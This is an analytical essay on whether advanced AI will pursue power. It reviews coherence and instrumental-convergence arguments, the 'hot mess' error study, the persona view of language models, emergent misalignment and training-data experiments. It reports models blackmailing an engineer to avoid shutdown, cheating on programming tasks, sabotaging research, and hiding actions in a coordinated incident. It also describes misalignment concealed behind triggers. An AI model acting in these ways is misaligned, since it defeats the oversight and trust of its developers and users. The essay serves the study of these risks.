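Real corporations are also less single-minded than the ones Chiang describes. Many pass up profitable crimes, and owners close thousands of companies every year with little resistance. Companies that do resist still have to deal with courts, competitors and customers.

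### Utility functions that fit anything

Omohundro argued that capable systems would remove inconsistencies from their preferences until they behaved like maximisers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can predict almost nothing about a system's behaviour from consistency alone. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

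The first premise has a very short proof. Take any system, and suppose we know which action it would take after every possible history of events. Then define a utility function over histories *h* and actions *a*:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A system gets the highest possible score at every step if we write the scoring function to match what it does. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It perfectly maximises such a function, but it has no use for money or computers and won't resist being switched off. Nobody can exploit it through a series of trades either, since it doesn't trade.

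The traveller who drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago might likewise enjoy driving in circles. The trip is wasteful only if the traveller cares about where they end up and how much fuel they have left. Similarly, to get from consistency to a dangerous AI, we have to assume that the AI cares about outcomes, which theorems about consistency don't prove. Shah still thinks that people will probably build goal-directed AI, but for other reasons.

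*Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that the argument is technically sound, but replies that if it's useful to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will look goal-directed. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, you first have to list all its twitches, so the function can't help you predict them. But if you know that Deep Blue is trying to win at chess, you can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen, even in a position nobody has seen before.

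Training can also supply the missing assumption. If developers score a system on the results it achieves over many steps, going round in circles gets a low score, and the training algorithm makes it less common. Grace (2021) also disagrees with Shah, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that inconsistent systems are under some pressure to become goal-directed. These replies are mostly persuasive, but they rely on a claim about how training and self-correction work in practice rather than on a theorem, and the pressure could turn out to be weak.

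### Systems that only lean towards a goal

Grace herself has argued that the pressure might not be strong enough to matter. In her list of counterarguments, she introduces the "pseudo-agent", a machine that pushes towards some goal without being a utility maximiser. It can make an outcome more likely in many circumstances and still fail to take a good opportunity to secure it.

Perfect maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so every real system, including a person, is a pseudo-agent to some extent. Grace imagines a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research and building a mining empire. A robot that tidies the house could sit near the thermostat, at the safe end, if it were built, as Grace imagines, from an enormous number of rules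 like "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy very reliably, and it would have no reason to make itself more coherent unless one of the rules led it to.

Even a system that tries to become more coherent might fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears, and fixes it by valuing them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it's as inconsistent as before. Grace guesses that such failures are less common than successes, but doesn't know.

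Grace also doubts that customers want maximisers. If you can't specify exactly what you want, a system that pursues your instructions to the limit will do things you dislike, and you'll pay more for one that doesn't. Employers, for example, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

A rule-following robot does badly in situations its rules don't cover, and companies buy AI agents largely to deal with those situations. A programming agent with a fixed rule for each known bug couldn't fix a new one. A system can also be dangerous even if it passes up most opportunities to do harm.

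Grace described what the world might look like if these doubts were right. In one sketch, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output, as an image generator does, without pursuing any goal. This now describes demand poorly. In another, AI systems make plans and forecasts "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", but don't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because such a person wouldn't do that. This still describes most commercial agents fairly well.

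### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful and asks what follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

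The argument for takeover needs the third claim, but its defenders often establish only the first and treat the rest as obvious. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. This is a better version of Mitchell's objection because it assumes only that an agent's actions depend on all of its goals together, not that AI resembles people.

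The coffee robot has one goal and no others to weigh against it, so in its case the second claim follows easily from the first. Defenders of the third claim usually say that real AI systems will also lack the goals that restrain us, because training will go wrong. Thorstad agrees that training does go wrong. In one experiment, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples come from very simple systems and are far less serious than the error a catastrophe would require.

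Thorstad tested this on one of Russell's scenarios, in which a superintelligence that wants to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being that superintelligence and say whether it would do this. The model refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by "cure cancer", but weak evidence about what they would do, since a system with terrible goals could give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes earlier in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower us wouldn't help itself by announcing its plans.

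### Counting reward functions

Thorstad also challenges the theorems of Turner and colleagues, under which staying on is best for most reward functions. He proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If the robot at the fork can choose between two rooms and a Dreamland with 18 states, it can end up in 20 places, and entering Dreamland is best for nine tenths of reward functions.

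If we accept this result, we can easily fix the danger by building a Dreamland and telling the AI about it. Thorstad thinks it's more natural to say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number too.

A defender of the theorems can answer that most of the goals we worry about concern the world outside the machine. An AI that wants more paperclips can't make any in Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it can count there. This answer works, but it assumes something about what the AI wants, and the theorems had seemed to need very few assumptions about that.

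Thorstad also objects to how the theorems define "most", which is by swapping rewards between states. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean it is only luck that he isn't one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her, most of the possible swaps would make him prefer a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

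This is the most damaging of his objections, because developers don't hand out rewards at random either. But it doesn't show that they'll succeed in giving an AI good values. Thorstad writes that a superintelligence with imperfect moral learning and training data would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but by the orthogonality thesis it could reach that conclusion and not care, so he also needs to argue that training makes AI systems care about what they learn.

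### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also considers random goals, but gets a different result from Turner and colleagues. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. For every way the world could turn out, we draw a random number for how much Sia would like it. The draws are independent, have the same average, and are each as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires, and that training her for a task doesn't make her more likely to want to do it.

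He proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. It doesn't matter if A is seizing a power station and B is delivering milk. When there are three or more options, however, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. Her expected utility for an option is an average of random numbers, weighted by how likely the option is to lead to each world, and averaging pulls extreme values towards the middle. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of that average is proportional to

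‖*P*ᴀ‖ = √(Σ *P*ᴀ(*W*)²)

where *P*ᴀ(*W*) is the probability that option A leads to world *W*. This is 1 for an option that leads to one world for certain, and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best of the three and also more likely to be the worst. So Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, but the effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, her chances of choosing the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%.

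When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping her desires unchanged, as Bostrom predicted, and one towards options that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such. Seizing power early may give her more choices, but it may also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

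Sia is a very odd agent because her desires are drawn independently. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, we learn nothing about how she would feel about a million and one. She therefore rarely wants more of anything in particular, so extra resources are much less useful to her. Most goals that people would give an AI, or that training would plausibly produce, are more orderly. For example, an AI might prefer more profit to less, or a longer run of proofreading without mistakes to a shorter one. Gallow's result is a strong objection to inferring from complete ignorance of an AI's goals that catastrophe is the default, but it doesn't apply to arguments that assume a particular kind of goal.

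Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always rank the agent's options by how much power they give. For example, it's hard to say whether ten million dollars or ten million followers gives someone more power until we know what they want to do.

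Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to their critics, still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AIs will seek power and self-preservation. They give two other reasons to doubt that we'll succeed in aligning AI with human values. They expect AIs to form goals that conflict with ours, and they find the track record of existing alignment techniques uninspiring. Combining these reasons makes sense because, if we already have grounds to expect an ambitious and harmful goal, we don't need to count all the possible goals.

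### Turner's doubts

Turner had doubts early on. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he softened an earlier claim because one relationship he had found between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological", as both sides of the equation depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a pretty good chance that a fully general theorem existed. He later published stronger results, then objected to how people used them.

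Turner has also argued that a trained system does not optimise reward. The theorems are about an agent that works out how to collect as much reward as possible. In practice, reinforcement learning uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model may never represent the reward, let alone pursue it. We therefore can't infer a trained system's goals from its reward function.

Thorstad describes an experiment that illustrates this. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and the agent also came to value the keys themselves. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

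Turner's argument is a good answer to the claim that every AI will take over its own reward counter. It's less reassuring about takeover in general, because the agent still ended up pursuing a goal its designers hadn't intended. A capable model could also learn how its developers score it and aim for the score. If Turner is right, an AI's goals are harder to predict, but it could still have them.

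### Whether models have consistent preferences

Shah's objection makes it hard to test whether a system is an optimiser, since every system maximises something. One solution is to fix the kind of thing the system might care about and then see whether its choices are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for language models by testing whether one utility function could account for a model's choices across many scenarios. A model that prefers A to B and B to C, for instance, should also prefer A to C. It found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that adjusting models' outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them as they become more autonomous.

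A model could have failed this test, so the result is informative in a way that describing Shah's twitching robot as an optimiser is not. But the study measured the preferences that models state when asked, and people can have consistent opinions about which charities are best without ever giving money. More capable models also make fewer mistakes of most kinds, so they may just be better at giving the same answer when a question is reworded. The study is decent evidence against the idea that models repeat opinions at random. It would take a different experiment to show that a model acts on its preferences when it has a job to do, or that it would go out of its way to satisfy them.

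### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. A system that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in a different way each time. The researchers separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

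Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose one clock is always 5 minutes fast, and another is 5 minutes fast half the time and 5 minutes slow the other half. Both have an average squared error of 25, but it's all bias for the first clock and all variance for the second. A third clock is 1 minute fast half the time and 7 minutes fast the other half. Its average squared error is also 25, of which 16 is bias squared and 9 is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 9/25, or 36%, for the third clock.

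The researchers usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. The tasks included questions about difficult science, general knowledge and AI safety, as well as real software bugs that the model had to fix to make the code pass its tests. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

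The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

Model size had a more mixed effect. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

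In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The models learned to predict the optimiser's next step. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go more quickly than they learned to follow a long path consistently.

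Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That's a reasonable reading of their data, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable in every respect. Suppose an old model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a new model has an error of 0.10, with 0.02 from bias and 0.08 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, even though the new model's answers vary less and are much closer to correct on average.

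The measure also compares separate attempts and doesn't capture how consistently a model pursues one goal within a single attempt. If an agent does its job properly 99 times and then spends ten hours skilfully stealing passwords on the hundredth attempt, most of the resulting error counts as variance, even though that attempt would still matter to people worried about takeover.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers think the training objectives fitted the tasks well. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias from the bad objective would come to dominate as models improve, which is close to Russell's concern.

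Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They point out that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. But Thorstad's answer to Turner applies here too. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they put considerable effort into making models achieve objectives.

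### Training for long tasks

The frontier models in the *Hot Mess* experiments came out in 2025, and companies have since put a great deal of work into training agents to carry out long tasks. There are good reasons to think that this training makes the optimiser model fit better.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds only about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate rises to about 90%. Training that rewards finished tasks therefore rewards agents for noticing that they've gone off course and finding another way to the result, rather than carrying on regardless.

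Hägele and colleagues found some signs that correction makes errors more consistent. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. An agent usually can't do this in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again, but the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help too. A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on long tasks, which their main results don't do.

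The Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated and hid their actions, is also hard to describe as a hot mess. Those agents were far from the robot with a rule for hallways on Grace's spectrum. But this is a single incident, and agents that fail in confused ways attract less attention, so we can't infer from it how common such coordinated behaviour is.

An AI can also optimise well during a task without having a goal that outlasts it. Most training tasks end, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the score, so training on them does little to encourage longer-term goals. That would change if companies trained agents on open-ended jobs, such as running a business, and scored them on results over months or years.

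## The view that language models are humanlike because of their training

Before a language model practices any tasks, it learns to continue trillions of tokens of mostly human writing. People who hold the third view in this dispute think this early training explains a lot about how the finished system behaves. Much of this writing is about people, and a model can't predict it well without learning how people think. In one example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude trained only to predict text completes a story about Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

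### From simulators to personas

The idea became popular among AI researchers through *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus posted online in September 2022. Janus thought that asking what a model like GPT-3 wants was a mistake, and compared a model trained only to predict text to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next but have no goals. In Janus's view, the characters in the text are what have wants, and the same model can produce a saint in one conversation and a murderer in another.

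Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, made a similar proposal in *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 Nature paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. If we describe a chatbot as playing a role, we can say what the character believes and wants without claiming that the machine believes or wants anything. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person normally picks one object at the start and answers questions about it. The chatbot says it has done the same, but if the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers.

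On this account, a chatbot that pleads for its life is playing a character who would plead, and has no self to preserve. Shanahan and his co-authors didn't find this very reassuring, since a model that can use tools can do real damage while it plays the part.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give a more exact version of this view, which they don't claim is original. The first stage of training teaches a model to simulate a huge number of real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects one character, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. They think it's risky to attribute goals or beliefs to the underlying model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with Hamlet.

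They describe each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts out 97% confident that the Assistant is a competent, helpful programmer, 2% that it's careless and 1% that it's malicious. Developers then train it on a reply that contains a security hole nobody asked for. Suppose also that a helpful programmer would write such a reply 1% of the time, a careless one 30% and a malicious one 60%. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 28%. After a second, it's about 65%, and the probability that the Assistant is helpful has fallen to about 2%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, all three characters would probably have supplied it, and the probabilities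 would hardly change. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong, but it shows why they expect small amounts of training to have wide effects.

The persona view predicts that training a model to do one bad thing will make it worse in unrelated ways, and that giving it permission to do that thing will largely prevent this. The other views don't lead to these predictions. Someone who thinks of AI as a simple machine would expect training on insecure code to produce little besides insecure code, while someone who thinks of it as an optimiser would have no obvious reason to expect permission to matter if training still rewards the same actions.

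### Amodei against the single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses personas to argue against two opposite positions. One, which he attributes to Yann LeCun, is that an AI can't go rogue because, like a robot vacuum cleaner, it has no source for such an impulse. Amodei answers that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests.

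The other position is that training will inevitably make AI seek power. As Amodei describes the argument, gaining power helps with so many different tasks that a model trained on enough of them will learn to seek power in general. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. It rests on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his experience, models are psychologically much messier. They inherit many humanlike motivations from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to do a job, so the model doesn't have to work out every step from the result it wants. For example, a model that has learned to fix bugs the way programmers do will start by reading the error message, even if taking control of the data centre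 would be useful.

Amodei still thinks things could go badly wrong. A model might rebel because it was trained on so many stories in which AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or conclude that it's in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. It could develop a personality that we'd call paranoid or violent in a human. He says even power-seeking could be part of a persona, since some people like the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than whatever masterminds are trying to achieve.

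A power-hungry persona and an optimiser can behave differently. The coffee robot disables its off switch only when that's worth the effort. A megalomaniac might grab power even when it's useless or harmful to the task, and a modest character might turn it down when it would help a great deal. To predict whether a persona would seek power, you'd want to know its character as well as the payoffs.

Amodei makes the pessimists sound more certain than many of them are. Omohundro and Bostrom, for example, allowed for exceptions. Amodei's alternative is also compatible with instrumental reasoning, because characters have goals too. A conscientious employee who wants to finish a project can see that being fired would prevent it. The persona view adds a reason to expect an AI to have other values as well, like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

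### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for personas is an unexpected result of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on intentionally insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Answers from models trained this way have expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model is "misaligned", roughly, if it behaves in ways its developers and users wouldn't want.

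Training on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave misaligned answers up to about 40% of the time on a small set of open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in models that reason before they answer.

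Permission seems to matter, as the persona view predicts. Marks and colleagues report that if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying.

Something similar happened in an experiment with Anthropic's real training environments, where a model could get a high score by cheating on programming tasks. Amodei says that a Claude model told not to cheat, but trained where cheating worked, decided that it must be a "bad person" and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model to cheat because doing so would help the company understand its training environments. The model still cheated, but it no longer took cheating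 as a sign of bad character. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that standard safety training made the cheating model behave well in chat, while it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

An optimiser could also learn to cheat in those environments. But cheating gets the same score with or without permission, so it's harder to see why cheating without permission would make an optimiser more destructive elsewhere than cheating with permission would.

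Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside a model that they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning apparently drew on a representation of villains that the model already had. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. The one for "evil" breaks down into more specific patterns, such as those for insults and psychological manipulation.

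Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found, however, that the effect varies a lot from question to question. They could partly predict how badly a model would do on a question from the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning. That fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model, but it doesn't show that the model contains a character. The model could instead have learned a general distinction between good and bad answers, and fine-tuning could push it towards the bad ones.

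*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to express unpopular aesthetic preferences made it misaligned. The researchers then asked this model to describe itself and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the descriptions. The fresh copy became misaligned at a slightly higher rate than the first fine-tuned model, mostly in what it did as an agent rather than in what it said. Training on the original GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself didn't have this effect. Perhaps the fresh copy learned a character from reading about it. But models can also pick up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text doesn't mention those traits, and the researchers say their result might be an example of this.

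In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers. The model then behaves well until something in its input resembles the harmful training. This makes testing harder, because a misaligned model can pass a test that doesn't include a trigger.

Good behaviour may spread in the same way as bad. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, suggests that narrow training in good conduct might produce a broader "emergent alignment". But he doesn't think current methods are nearly reliable enough for much more powerful systems. In his research, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when users said they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A loyal employee might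 bias an answer in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

### Stories about hostile AI

If models learn characters from text, stories about AI takeover could help cause what they describe. A model might be trained on many stories, articles and forum posts in which an AI deceives people to avoid being switched off, and learn that AIs in text tend to do that. Developers then train it to play an AI. In a situation like those in the stories, it would predict what an AI would do next, and because it is the AI, its prediction would also be its action. Alex Turner, whose theorems about power-seeking appear above, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025.

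Stories about AI pose a problem that stories about human characters such as Macbeth don't quite pose, because the model is going to play the role of an AI.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private train of thought, in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and let it finish the sentence. Claude gave the goal as "making paperclips". It had evidently read about the paperclip maximiser, since the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training would reward an interest in paperclips. The answer isn't evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the text the researchers wrote already assumed one.

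Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary web text.
- Another read the same text after a filter had removed most writing about AI, along with documents that mentioned evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter removed about 9% of the documents.
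- Others read the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents in which AIs behaved badly.
- Others read the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AIs faced the same temptations and behaved well.

The artificial documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and plot summaries. Some models were trained on them throughout, and the documents made up about 1% of their training text. Other models were trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end, when the documents made up half the text.

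The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of two-way choices. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the new model loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The "unseen" questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no artificial documents about them. The last column gives the results on the main questions after the models had gone through ordinary training as assistants.

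| What the model read about AI | Main questions | Unseen questions | Main questions, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI writing removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

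Reading about AI can clearly change how a model answers. The increase from 45% to 74% is the best evidence that reading about bad AIs makes a model behave worse, and the effect mostly carried over to questions the documents didn't cover. Good examples have an even larger effect.

But bad examples were less consistently harmful than the headline result suggests. When they were spread throughout training, they raised the rate of bad choices by only six points on the main questions and not at all on the unseen ones. After assistant training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, removing every bad example from the training data might be a poor way to get a safe model. Based on the table, adding good examples seems to work much better than filtering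 out bad ones.

The models were also small and far behind the best ones, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run of each kind. The models were tested on choosing between A and B, which isn't the same as acting. The artificial documents described situations very similar to those in the main questions, which probably explains part of their effect.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed safety research and news along with *The Terminator*. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues added fictional stories about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. These were much less effective than documents about how AIs behave in high-stakes situations. They think too much of the stories' text may have been plot and scenery, or the small models may have been unable to apply lessons from gentle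 stories to serious choices.

Anthropic has had more success with fiction. In 2025 it found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down in a made-up scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, because its safety training had consisted mostly of chat and hadn't taught it how Claude should behave as an agent. In one test, Claude behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which is hard to explain unless the name "Claude" helps bring out a particular character.

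Anthropic trained models on fictional stories in which an AI acts admirably, though the stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports that a model given the chance to sabotage cancer research did so over 65% of the time before this training and about 45% of the time afterwards. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

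Training the model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the user had an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. A system that had learned only which actions to avoid would have gained little from these conversations, whereas learning to be the sort of character who gives good advice would help both when advising a user and when facing a temptation itself.

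Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, goes beyond the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail became less common when they added stories about good AI, but they didn't test whether removing the evil ones would stop it. The good stories could have helped even if the evil ones hadn't caused the blackmail. Combined with the experiments of Tice and colleagues, the result makes it plausible that writing about hostile AI contributes to the problem, but nobody has shown that it's the main cause.

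The same mechanism may have worse effects in the future. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Evan Hubinger worries that models will start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, which people write about much more darkly than chatbots.

### A humanlike surface

People who expect takeover from an optimiser can accept nearly all of this evidence and still doubt that it shows what a much more capable model would do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting a character is different from being one. An actor can learn exactly how drunk people talk without getting drunk. By the same reasoning, a model that can say everything a kind person would say needn't have anything like kindness inside it.

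Yudkowsky made a related argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Some web pages list scrambled codes, each followed by the text that produced it. The person who made the page started with the text and ran a program to get the code, which is easy. A model that predicts the page from left to right has to work out the text from the code, which is practically impossible. Predicting what people write can therefore be much harder than writing it, and takes different abilities, so a system that does it may not work like a person at all.

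AI researchers often draw this idea as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask represents the Assistant, and the monster represents the underlying model. In the strongest version of this idea, the model has goals of its own and could one day stop acting as the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues answer mainly by looking for signs of a monster behind the Assistant. If it had its own plans, they might show when the model isn't playing the Assistant. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a model without assistant training might. They also cite evidence that the model uses the same internal patterns for the Assistant as for human characters. One pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other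 characters exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

Other results fit this view less well. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude will get a pleasant probability puzzle (heads) or have to help poison a city's water supply (tails). Asked to continue the *user's* words, Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The version without assistant training was typically close to fifty-fifty. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model predicted the user would say, so later training does more than give the model a character to play. Marks and colleagues say several of the views they consider can explain this, including the shoggoth.

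They count Claude's humanlike behaviour as evidence for personas, but when Claude does something no person would do, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they usually say it is playing a humanlike character badly. That's reasonable for arithmetic, but if they explain every inhuman action this way, it's hard to see what would count against the theory. The predictions about permission and advice are better evidence because they could easily have failed.

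So far the evidence counts against the idea that today's models contain a fully formed, inhuman mind with secret plans. It does much less to show that a humanlike character will stay humanlike in situations that nobody has written about. Two models that behave alike in ordinary situations may behave very differently in an unusual one, such as having a real opportunity to take over the world.

### Whether reinforcement learning wears the persona away

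Programs that learned chess and Go purely by reinforcement learning, without any human games, became superhuman at both games without a persona. So agency doesn't have to come from human characters, and the more reinforcement learning contributes to a model, the less we should rely on the persona view.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse what a model already has. They compare this to evolution, which made the bat's wing and the whale's flipper out of the same bones as the human hand. The comparison partly counts against their view, because whales can't pick things up even though their flippers have finger bones.

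The evidence is mixed on how much a model gains from later training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. A comparison of models before and after assistant training found that under 1% of internal features were new. But they acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding old features than new ones.

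A model could also learn to switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. In their example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers reward it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob tells the truth and Alice never answers the question, so the system deceives people even though neither character is dishonest, and checking each character for honesty would not reveal the deception.

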